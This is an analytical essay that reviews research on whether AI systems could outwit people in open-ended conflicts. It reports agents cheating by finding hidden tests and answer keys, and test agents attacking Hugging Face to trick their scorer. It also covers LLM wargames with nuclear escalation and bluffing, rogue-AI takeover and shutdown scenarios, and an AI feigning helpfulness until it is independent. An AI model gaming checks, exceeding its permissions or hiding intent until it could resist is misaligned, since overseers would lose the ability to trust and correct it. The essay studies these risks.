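*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) changes a hidden rule without warning. An agent sees a series of cases from a field such as cybersecurity or healthcare and chooses among four responses of increasing strength. It isn't told which facts about a case matter, but it can invent test cases to see how well each response would do. Partway through, the software replaces one of the facts that matter and reverses the effect of another.

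On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 and GPT-6 Sol 62. The other six models scored 53 or less. Removing the change raised scores by an average of 6.2 points, and by 14.7 for the model that gained most. So most models struggled to discover the rule even without a change, and the change made this somewhat harder. GPT-6 Sol did about as well with the change as without it, unlike the Atari programs, whose performance collapsed, although the two tests measure performance differently. Wang and colleagues did not test Astra. The changes also follow a preset plan, whereas a human enemy would look for the change that hurt the agent most.

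### Opponents who respond

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 include opponents that change how they play while the rules stay fixed. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), an AI system plays a repeated game in which each side can cooperate or defect. When a cooperative opponent switched to defecting, the system's cooperation rate fell by about 20 percent and then slowly recovered. The paper describes the recovery as adjustment but also calls defection the best response, so returning to cooperation looks more like a mistake.

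*Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) analyzes a harder problem, in which the opponent learns from every attempt to exploit it. In its example, two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever empties the pile wins. A player facing three stones will lose unless her opponent errs, because he can always take whatever she leaves. Suppose he errs half the time at first but only a tenth of the time after some experience. Her early record of winning half her games then greatly overstates her chances in the next one. She can't test a strategy without using it, and he learns from each use, much as a defender learns from a first surprise attack what to look for.

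AI agents have also competed with people at games that were new to both. Each year Tsinghua University's programming contest publishes the rules of a new game, and contestants write programs to play it and improve them through practice matches. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) reports that the strongest of seven AI setups reached the top of the human rankings in six games. None did so in the other six, which generally had more complex rules. Opponents in these contests could be inventive only within the published rules.

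In Nomic, a game introduced by Peter Suber, changing the rules is a move. *NomicLaw* (2025) borrows part of this idea by having language models propose and vote on laws for imaginary disputes about AI. A winning proposal earns 10 points and a tied one earns 5, but the models' laws don't change the voting or scoring rules.

Nobody seems to have published a test in which an opponent rewrites the rules in response to what an AI system does. One reason may be that such a test would be hard to referee. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) reports Suber's view that writing a program to keep track of Nomic's rules would be as hard as playing the game, because someone would have to keep modifying the program. Researchers who compare AI models usually want software that can score many games automatically, so they have to decide in advance what each move achieves.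 If players could invent any move, the test would need an umpire, as Millennium Challenge did.

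## Do open-ended AI agents act outside the rules they are given?

In the tests of hidden and changing rules, the software allowed only the moves that its programmers had written. An AI agent working on an ordinary computer has more freedom, and some agents break the rules of their tests without being asked. In June, METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, found that one OpenAI model cheated so much that METR couldn't reliably measure its abilities. Some defenses of the strong claim assume that only people can use the four exits, and this kind of cheating is relevant to that assumption.

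Breaking a rule, inventing a useful strategy and carrying it out are separate abilities. A student who copies from a neighbor breaks a rule without inventing anything, and a novelist can invent a clever burglary that she couldn't carry out.

### What "open-ended" means

People often call a system open-ended if it keeps coming up with new things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give the term a precise meaning. They imagine a system that produces a series of things, such as aircraft designs, and an observer who studies the series and tries to predict what comes later. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting design number *T* after seeing the first *t* designs. The system is open-ended for that observer if the series has two properties:

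- It is novel. If the observer stops learning at any point *t*, then for every later design *T* there is a still later one, *T*′, that she predicts worse on average: ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
- It is learnable. If she sees more of the series before making her prediction, so that *t*′ is greater than *t*, her average error falls: ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*).

Suppose an engineer who has seen 10 designs predicts the 20th with an error of 3 points and the 40th with an error of 5. The later design is harder to predict, as novelty requires. If her error on the 40th falls to 2 after she has seen 30 designs, she is also learning. A television that shows random static isn't open-ended, because it stops surprising her once she knows the static is random. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels isn't open-ended either, because the earlier channels don't help her predict the next.

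A system can be open-ended even when it can only choose from a fixed set of actions. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which kept finding winning ways to play that human experts didn't expect but could learn from. They call its ability narrow and say the rules of Go made the search for new strategies manageable.

They did not count the language models of 2024 as open-ended, because a model trained on fixed data can't keep surprising an observer who has learned what the data contain. They expected this to change if models could set themselves tasks, test their ideas against evidence and learn from the results. Some agents now do part of this, as Astra did when it checked its predictions in ARC-AGI-3. It's harder to keep producing novelty. AdA, an earlier DeepMind agent, trained in a world with 25 billion possible tasks, but its gains in new abilities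 still began to level off after about a month.

This definition suits invention better than conflict, because it doesn't require new things to be useful. It also requires that an observer can learn from what she has seen, but a defender has most to fear from an attacker whose past moves teach the defender nothing. Hughes and colleagues have a similar worry about safety, which is that people can't supervise a system once they no longer understand what it produces. At that point the system also stops being open-ended for them. In a conflict, the open-ended agent that matters is one that forms its own subgoals and keeps finding new, useful actions in surroundings that nobody has fully described.

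### High scores by the wrong route

*Specification gaming* means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known example from about a decade earlier, in which an AI agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The agent broke no rule of the game, but its designers had rewarded something other than the racing they wanted.

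Agents that write software can go further outside the rules, because their computers allow actions that the test's designers never considered. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes uncovered hidden tests or hidden code containing the expected answer instead of solving the problem. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software.

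METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The estimate depended mostly on how METR counted the cheating:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
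| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR had to decide how to score an unexpected move, as a wargame's umpire does, and it published an estimate for each way of counting. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust.

These tests are good evidence that the model broke rules and that its methods worked, since it used them on real software and no umpire had to imagine the result. They are weaker evidence that the model can invent methods, since looking for the answer key is an old idea. OpenAI says most such shortcuts are simple, though they have become more complex as models have improved. METR thinks the wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats, and it can count only the cheating it detects. If a future model appeared to misbehave much less, METR would worry that the model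 had learned to hide its misbehavior.

A month later, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their computer-security skills broke the rules and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although no human had directed them to. An inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, summarized in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

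The agents broke rules and carried out a difficult operation that affected Hugging Face, so people aren't the only ones who can act outside the contest they are given. According to Greenblatt, the reason for joining that appeared most often in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They were mistaken about the scorer, and OpenAI says the effort did nothing to improve their scores.

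In Huizinga's terms, the agents behaved like cheats, because their efforts made sense only if the test's result still counted. OpenAI also found that they rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves were in that unsolved group. An agent that could earn partial credit for calling off a task, as in SAIL-ON's military scenario, might be less likely to look for a solution somewhere it shouldn't.

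The incident provides limited evidence about war. OpenAI was running the agents with fewer safeguards than it uses for the public. The METR and Redwood inquiry covered little more than one week of activity and relied on data OpenAI provided. An agent attacking a computer can often see within seconds whether an idea worked and then try another, which is rarely possible in war.

### Wargames with a list of moves

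In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) also put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In each simulation, one model played eight nations that interacted for 14 simulated days. Each day the model wrote down its private reasoning for each nation, then chose up to three actions and sent as many messages as it liked. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences and didn't mention that this was a simulation.

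Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used newer models and a two-sided nuclear crisis. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action. The action didn't have to match the announcement, so a model could bluff.

| | Rivera and colleagues | Payne |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4-Base | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash |
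| Games | 150 (ten for each model in each of three scenarios) | 21 |
| Listed options | 27, from peaceful diplomacy to nuclear attack | 30, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war |
| Who decided the results | Fixed effects for each action, with GPT-3.5 describing the consequences | A formula, with random accidents |

Both studies used a closed action space. In Rivera and colleagues' game, a model that chose a cyberattack only had to name the target, and the software applied the effects. The model didn't have to find a weakness in the target's computers or keep the operation secret. Models wrote their messages freely but chose their actions from a list, as Cicero did in Diplomacy.

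Rivera and colleagues scored each action for escalation, from −2 for easing tension to 60 for a nuclear attack, so one nuclear attack offset 30 actions that eased tension. No model showed a statistically significant decline in escalation over the 14 days in any scenario. GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02 in a scenario that began without any conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, which hadn't had the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear actions about 7 percent of the time. All five models are now several generations old.

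At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of Payne's 21 games. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the accident rule, which sometimes replaces a chosen action with a more severe one, escalated a less severe choice.

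Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. His scoring formula may be a simpler explanation. The side that escalates more gains ground in proportion to the difference, and a big enough lead wins the game. A side that concedes therefore loses more ground unless its opponent backs down too. In a real crisis, a concession can bring a settlement that leaves both sides better off, as the withdrawal of missiles from Cuba did in 1962. The models could see how earlier turns had ended, so their refusal to concede may have been a sensible response to the formula.

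Deadlines seem to have changed GPT-5.2's play. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of eight with one. In one game with a deadline, it had gained a reputation for not carrying out its threats, and Gemini cited that reputation when it predicted a conventional attack. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign. If all defeats count the same, this was a gamble for resurrection, a risky move by a player who otherwise expects to lose. Payne cautions that the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways too, and 21 games is a small sample.

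The strike surprised Gemini even though it was on the list both sides had. The models also found useful strategies among the listed moves. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low. Once its actions approached or crossed the nuclear threshold, it went beyond its announcements in 60 to 70 percent of cases, and its opponents failed to adjust. It won eight of its twelve games against other models. This is some evidence of strategic skill, but none of these games could test whether a model would think of a move the researchers had left out.

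Neither study included human players. According to Payne, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. He reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly influenced by how the scenario was presented. That comparison also used older models, so its results may not hold for current ones.

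### Freely written moves and the umpire

A wargame could test inventiveness by letting players write their own moves. A language model would be a convenient umpire because it can read any move and answer immediately, but it may accept a move that wouldn't work in reality.

Suppose a player proposes to cut off the enemy's fuel in four steps: persuade a neighboring country to close a pipeline, buy up the available tankers, win over a port workers' union and keep the plan secret until it is ready. If each step really has a 50 percent chance, and the steps are independent, the plan works one time in 16. An umpire that gives each step a 90 percent chance because it sounds plausible would let the plan succeed about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). None of the four estimates looks absurd, but together they make the plan seem more than ten times as likely to work as it is.

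Human umpires make such mistakes too. The intelligence staff at Millennium Challenge, for example, assumed that Red would switch to cell phones. But human umpires can ask someone who has run a port. A model that judges only the written proposal might rate a well-written plan above a clumsily written one that would work better.

The danger grows if a player trains on the umpire's decisions, because it would learn to write whatever the umpire accepts, another case of specification gaming. Its win rate could rise steadily while its plans became no more likely to succeed outside the game. This is harder with a fixed list of actions, because their effects don't depend on how well a player describes them. Rivera and colleagues limited the problem by using fixed numbers to determine how each action changed a nation's military strength, though GPT-3.5's descriptions could still influence what the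 nations did next.

Researchers who use language models to grade other models' work face a similar problem. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) draws on traditional wargaming for ways to improve that grading. It cites a proposal by Verga and colleagues (2024) to replace a single AI judge with a panel of different models. A panel can correct one model's odd judgment, but it won't help much if all the models make the same mistake.

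### How varied are the ideas?

Models may share ideas as well as mistakes. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that different language models give very similar answers even to open-ended requests. In one example, the models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers fell into just two clusters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute this. When they looked at what each answer compared time to, several methods of analysis contradicted the claim that there were only two groups. They also object that the original study compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, because two answers about time will naturally resemble each other more than either resembles an answer about something else. They attribute much of the original effect to this comparison, though some additional similarity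 remained in their analysis. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

Variety would matter in a conflict because it makes plans harder to predict. Suppose a planner asks ten models to each give one of 100 possible plans. If every plan is equally likely, the planner can expect between nine and ten different ones. If each model has a 40 percent chance of giving plan A and a 40 percent chance of giving plan B, with the other 98 plans equally sharing the remaining 20 percent, the planner can expect only about four. A defender who asked similar models the same question would probably see A and B too, and could prepare for both.

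Payne's games show that models can still act very differently. In the same alliance crisis, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. Because they all chose from the same list of moves, the games show which moves each model preferred but don't measure how many new ones it could have thought of.

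Average similarity is also a poor guide to rare ideas, and an attacker may need only one. In the example with 98 unusual plans, each answer has about a 0.2 percent chance of being any particular unusual plan. An attacker who asked 1,000 times would have about an 87 percent chance of getting that particular plan at least once. The attacker would still have to pick it out from the other answers, which could be harder than coming up with it if there were no way to try them.

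## Does an open action space favor people or a more inventive AI?

An attacker who got 1,000 plans from a language model would still have to find out which ones worked. Suppose each plan has a 0.1 percent chance of being decisive, regardless of how the others turn out. A side that tries 100 plans has about a 9.5 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) that at least one is decisive, while a side that tries 10,000 has a chance of more than 99.9 percent. With these numbers, an open action space strongly favors whoever has more ideas, which could well be an AI system running as thousands of copies.

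Now suppose both sides have to try their plans in the world, and each has the time and money for only 100 trials. The AI can't test its other 9,900 plans, so its chance falls to the same 9.5 percent unless it can pick out the better plans beforehand. If the plans that pass its screening each have a 1 percent chance of working instead of 0.1 percent, 100 trials give it a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that works.

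A failed attempt can also end the contest. If each failure has a 5 percent chance of exposing the attacker, and exposure stops it for good, an attacker whose plans each have a 0.1 percent chance of working has only about a 2 percent chance of winning, even with an unlimited supply of plans. If each plan has a 1 percent chance of working, the chance of winning rises to about 17 percent. An attacker that must stay hidden therefore gains more from judging its ideas well than from having many of them.

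How easily a plan can be tested depends on the kind of conflict. Someone looking for weaknesses in a program can repeatedly attack a private copy of it without anyone noticing, but nobody can test an attack on a government that way. People can also try different things in many places at once. If a thousand groups each try a different plan with a 0.1 percent chance of success, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds. They lose this advantage if they all try the same plan, which copies of a single AI model could also do.

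### Options that nobody foresaw

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about AI since the 2000s, makes the best-known argument that openness favors the AI. In entries for the website Arbital, he calls a domain *rich* if it contains more ways of reaching a goal than people can survey. Tic-tac-toe on paper isn't rich, because anyone can learn all the useful moves. A game between two people in a bar is, since one of them could bribe the other or spill a drink on the board. His argument goes roughly like this:

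1. Nearly everything people care about happens in rich domains.
2. In a rich domain, a more intelligent agent considers options that others have missed, and some of these work better.
3. People therefore can't protect themselves by listing what the agent might do and blocking each item.
4. Some of its options may depend on facts that people don't know, so they might not see the danger even if they read the plan.

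Yudkowsky imagines someone from the Middle Ages studying the design of an air conditioner. They could understand every part of the design and still not expect it to blow cold air, because they wouldn't know that a gas cools as it expands.

People who doubt that victories in games matter argue that nobody can list an opponent's moves in a real conflict. Yudkowsky starts from the same fact and draws the opposite conclusion. He and Nate Soares restated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), comparing a superintelligence to a strong chess program. An amateur can predict that the program will win without being able to predict its moves.

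The argument is weakest where it assumes that, because people have missed some options, the AI can find and carry out one that wins. Medieval doctors missed antibiotics, but even a genius among them couldn't have discovered penicillin just by thinking, because that took observation, equipment and many failed experiments. The argument is also hard to test, because whenever a critic shows how to block a plan, its defenders can say that a smarter agent would have chosen a different one.

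Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, adds a military reason to expect the AI to do well. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the danger, exhaustion, ignorance and bad luck that spoil plans in war. Compagnoni thinks a superintelligence would suffer almost no friction compared with people because it would adjust to events immediately, although he grants that perfect knowledge is impossible. Quick thinking removes delays in making decisions, but it doesn't make a ship cross an ocean faster or stop a drone's motor from failing.

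### Playing without a queen

Chess players can measure how much material makes up for a lack of skill by playing at odds, where the stronger player starts with some pieces missing. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tried this against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. Titotal estimates his own rating at about 1100, compared with about 2200 for a master.

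| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | Nine wins in ten games |
| Two bishops | Two wins in four games |
| Rook | One win in about 50 games |
| Knight | Lost every game |

He won by trading pieces whenever he could. By the usual point values, a player whose opponent starts without a queen leads 39 to 30, or by 30 percent. Once both sides have lost their bishops and knights, the lead is 27 to 18, or 50 percent. Trading also leaves the program fewer pieces to set traps with. An extra rook was much less useful, because it sits in a corner until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

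Stockfish wasn't built for these games, however. It chooses moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply well, and a player without a queen is lost against perfect replies. A program designed to account for human mistakes can do much better. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 slow games that such a program played without a rook, against players who had an average rating of 2166 and were competing for prize money. Leela moved at the speed of a fast game and handled up to 12 opponents at once on a home computer, yet it won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. Everyone who beat it played with at least 97 percent accuracy, as measured afterward by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90 to 92 percent.

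The people who beat Leela won as titotal had, by simplifying the position. Leela played to keep the board complicated until its opponent overlooked something. This counts against the strong claim, because in odds chess complexity helps the more skillful side, while the side with more material does better with fewer possibilities left.

People also did much better with time to think. In games of about three minutes a side, Leela, playing without a rook, won 39, drew 11 and lost nine against grandmasters from the world's top 50. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games, a player rated about 2400, far below those grandmasters, would break even. An AI at a material disadvantage would therefore have reason to force a fast conflict, and people would have reason to slow it down.

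All of these players kept to the rules. A reader of titotal's essay pointed out that a losing chess player who flips the board probably forfeits, unless he can overpower or coerce the judges. The tests show how much skill can make up for missing pieces when nobody can bring new ones, but in a war the side that starts with less can steal, buy or build more. titotal concedes that secrets, new technology and betrayal all favor the more intelligent side, but he thinks people's lead in resources could be enormous if they caught a hostile AI early, while it still depended on them for electricity and servers. Another reader replied that catching it early is itself a contest of intelligence.

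### What people hold

The AI may start at a much greater disadvantage than a missing queen. In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a single agent must defeat every nation with whatever it has at the start. He compares it to a game of StarCraft in which the AI has one unit and its opponents' bases cover the rest of the map. Intelligence can't help if no winning move exists. Hoel also asks how an agent could outmaneuver all of humanity when it can't predict next week's weather.

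A reader answered that you don't have to predict the weather if your plan works in any weather. The reader also noticed how much depends on Hoel's claim that nobody could win *consistently*. People would have good reason to worry about an AI that won one time in a hundred, especially if many such systems existed. Hoel's game also pits a single AI against all of humanity. Companies are already giving AI systems computers, money and access to their networks, so a hostile system might start with far more than one unit.

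Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, discusses a country that uses artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broadly human abilities) against other countries. He gives several reasons to expect a smaller advantage than enthusiasts predict:

- Opponents make themselves unpredictable by mixing their strategies, so even a perfect intelligence will often lose.
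- The best plan available may still be a gamble. Germany's attack through the Ardennes in 1940 could have ended with its army surrounded if the Allies had understood it sooner.
- Each new weapon leads to countermeasures. In Ukraine, both sides answered drones with jamming and with simple nets.
- Machines get destroyed in battle, so an army that relies on them can fight only as fast as its factories replace them.
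- Winning battles doesn't produce obedience, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

Randomizing among strategies protects people less than the other defenses do. It works well against an opponent who is better at predicting people, but poorly against one who finds new moves, like the fourth gesture in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example.

The argument about factories is much stronger, because it also applies to moves nobody has thought of. Even a brilliant new weapon needs metal, electricity and somewhere to build it. Software is the main exception, since copying it costs almost nothing, and Weisiger agrees that AGI is most likely to outperform people in computer attacks. He points out that it would have no reliable way into computers that aren't connected to a network, though it might still reach some of them. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached isolated computers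 at an Iranian nuclear plant, probably on a USB drive.

The difficulty of governing a defeated people would matter little to an AI that wanted only their land or power stations.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for people in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it control. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so companies and governments have many chances to limit its effects, even if it learns to improve itself. Narayanan's slides on the essay give self-driving cars as an example of slow progress from invention to use, because the cars took decades to learn from real roads, where a failed trial can kill someone.

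The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a difficult case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because the agents that carried it out were still being tested. A company can give a system considerable power before selling it. Competition may also weaken the limits they rely on. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish expects profit and the race between the United States and China to speed AI past those limits. But Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power explains why an AI that beats everyone at chess isn't dangerous, while a less capable one that runs a city's water supply might be.

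### Switching it off

If a hostile AI gained power, people could try to take its hardware away. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a scientist at the research organization RAND, examines how the United States might do this in an extreme case. Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread or soon will spread around the world, that it threatens a catastrophe, and that there is no time for long negotiations with other countries.

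| Response | What it would take | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Damage electronics with nuclear explosions at high altitude | About 150 explosions to hit a tenth of the world's land hard | Buildings shield computers, and other nuclear powers might retaliate |
| Shut down the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses | Control of 12 organizations, nine of them based in the United States | The AI could use the numerical addresses directly |
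| Withdraw the internet's main routes | Control of nearly all the largest network operators, most of them probably abroad | The AI might find routes through smaller networks |
| Disconnect cables and exchange points | Work at hundreds of sites around the world | Satellites and private cables would still carry traffic |
| Release other AI programs to fight it | Programs that can break into computers and compete with the hostile AI | They might lose, or people might lose control of them |

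The nuclear option works through an electromagnetic pulse, which drives a surge of current through anything that conducts electricity. A peak pulse could put 500 volts across a one-centimeter antenna, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding cuts the pulse to a tenth of its strength, and data centers may offer similar protection. Power grids are more exposed, but people need them too, so the attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than everyone trying to stop it.

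Shutting down the internet has a similar drawback. It would slow the AI's spread but leave it on the computers it already controlled, and people would have to organize the rest of the fight without the internet. Vermeer also notes that people built the directory of website names because they have trouble remembering numbers, which machines can do easily.

He thinks other AI programs are the most likely of these options to work, though still highly speculative. One kind, "digital vermin", would spread through computers and use up the processing power that the hostile AI needed. Another would hunt the AI and delete it. A hostile AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines, whereas the hunters could have whole data centers. Using hunters may be the best way for people to exploit their material advantage, because people wouldn't have to be more inventive than the AI. But a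 hunter may be too slow if it needs human approval at every step, and could become a second hostile AI if it doesn't.

Vermeer's results show that responses that do little damage work early and locally, while those left after a hostile AI has spread are destructive and unreliable. Being able to escalate doesn't help people much if each escalation destroys what they are trying to protect. The results don't show that people would lose, because Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data center, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI.

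### When nobody needs the strikers

People could also refuse to work for the AI, or for a ruler who used it. Civil resistance has beaten armed governments, but only where the government needed the people who refused, and AI labor could remove that need.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, examines the danger from human leaders. A traditional coup needs soldiers to seize buildings and officials to keep the country running, and they can refuse, as many did to Marcos in 1986. The report describes three ways AI could help a small group overcome this obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey him alone. Someone at an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people use. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself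 and use them to plan, persuade and attack.

In the earlier example of a government that got 80 percent of its revenue from its citizens' work, a strike by half of them cost it 40 percent of its revenue. If AI systems took over most of the work, so that citizens accounted for only 8 percent, an equally large and determined strike would cost it 4 percent, and the government could wait for the strike to end.

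Davidson and colleagues recommend designing AI systems to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most capable ones. These measures would preserve some of the protection that human soldiers provide when they refuse orders. An AI soldier would refuse to fire on a crowd, as Marcos's marines did, but only if the person giving the orders couldn't retrain it.

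People could lose their leverage without a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. It is sensible for a company to replace its staff with cheaper AI systems, since it may otherwise lose customers to a rival. Governments then depend more on taxing AI companies and less on taxing wages, so they have less reason to listen to voters. This can happen without any AI system wanting power, and it may be so gradual that people never see a clear moment to resist.

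People can keep rights after others stop needing their work. Retired people in many countries, for example, do no paid work and still have pensions and considerable political influence. But this is weak evidence of how a government would treat its citizens if it needed hardly any of them, because retired people live among workers who expect to retire one day, and under governments that still need workers' support.

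People wouldn't all lose their leverage at once. AI systems need chips, electricity, cooling and repairs, so technicians at chip factories and power stations might still be able to stop them after office workers no longer could. Robots could eventually take over those jobs too. To work, a general strike would have to happen before automation was complete, when many people might still see no reason to strike.

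### Could the two sides make a deal?

People might not have to defeat an AI to be safe from it. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model from the study of war, in which fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of it, and each side has a 50 percent chance of winning the rest. On average, fighting gives each side 0.5 × 80 = 40 percent of the original total. Any division that gives both sides more than that is better for both than war, so they have good reason to settle.

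The bargain breaks down if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each side thinks its own chance is 70 percent, each expects 0.7 × 80 = 56 percent from fighting, and no division can give them both that much. Goldstein expects such disagreements between people and AI systems to be common because they would have no earlier wars to learn from, AI abilities are hard to measure, and many people would assume that a machine could never be a serious opponent.

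An open action space makes agreement even harder. A side that has found a new move could prove its strength by showing the move to the other side, but the other side could then prepare for it, and the move would lose much of its value. If the first side only claims to have a new move, the other side has reason to doubt it, since the claim may be a bluff.

Goldstein's other main worry is that the AI will keep getting stronger. Suppose people have a 70 percent chance of winning today, so they expect 56 percent from fighting and the AI expects 24. A 60–40 division in people's favor leaves both better off than fighting. A few years later, the AI's chance of winning has risen to 90 percent, so it expects 0.9 × 80 = 72 percent from fighting and has no reason to accept 40. People can foresee this, so they have a reason to attack while they are still ahead, and the AI has a reason to strike before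 they do. A deal over an off switch has the same problem, because an AI that accepts the switch becomes weaker and can't be sure that people will keep their other promises.

Fighting would also be hard to limit. Human enemies have sometimes spared each other's cities or stopped at a coastline, because each side had something similar to protect and could recognize the same line. An AI might have no cities or civilians to protect. Goldstein suggests capping increases in AI capabilities, measuring them better, and giving AI systems territory or a part in democratic politics. Territory would give an AI something to lose, which would make threats and promises more effective. But if the territory contained power stations and chip factories, the AI would need people less.

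Goldstein's model applies to AI systems about as powerful as humanity. A much stronger system might lose so little by fighting that it had no reason to offer people anything, which he compares to people stepping on anthills. Bargaining therefore protects people most while they can still do serious damage to the AI.

### Acting together and replying last

Nearly 200 governments and many more companies control the land, factories and weapons that give people their advantage, and they don't trust one another. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, but many thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies joined him. A hostile AI could likewise offer one government help against another, or work for a company that chose not to ask how the AI made it money.

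Even a single government may struggle to agree on what is happening. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise about a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants played the president's senior security advisers and had to work out what the attack meant before they could recommend a response. Vermeer thinks agreements made before a crisis would give countries options that none has on its own.

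AI systems may have trouble working together too. Copies of one model can share information quickly, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, but a system that builds a more capable successor has to ensure that the successor shares its goals. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, describes a system that finds building a successor too risky and flees instead. It would then have to compete with its current abilities, which would give people a better chance.

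The order of moves can matter more than intelligence. In rock-paper-scissors, anyone who sees the other player's gesture before choosing their own will win every round, even against a genius. People can move last as long as an AI runs on machines that they can reach and it can't replace. If the AI disabled the workers who run the power grid, it would soon lose electricity. An AI with copies in many countries and robots to maintain them could survive people's best response and then move again.

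An AI that understood this would have reason to be helpful and wait until it no longer needed people, so its good behavior before then would be weak evidence that it was safe. It would be easiest for people to limit such a system while it still depended on them, but that is also when they would have the least proof that limits were needed.
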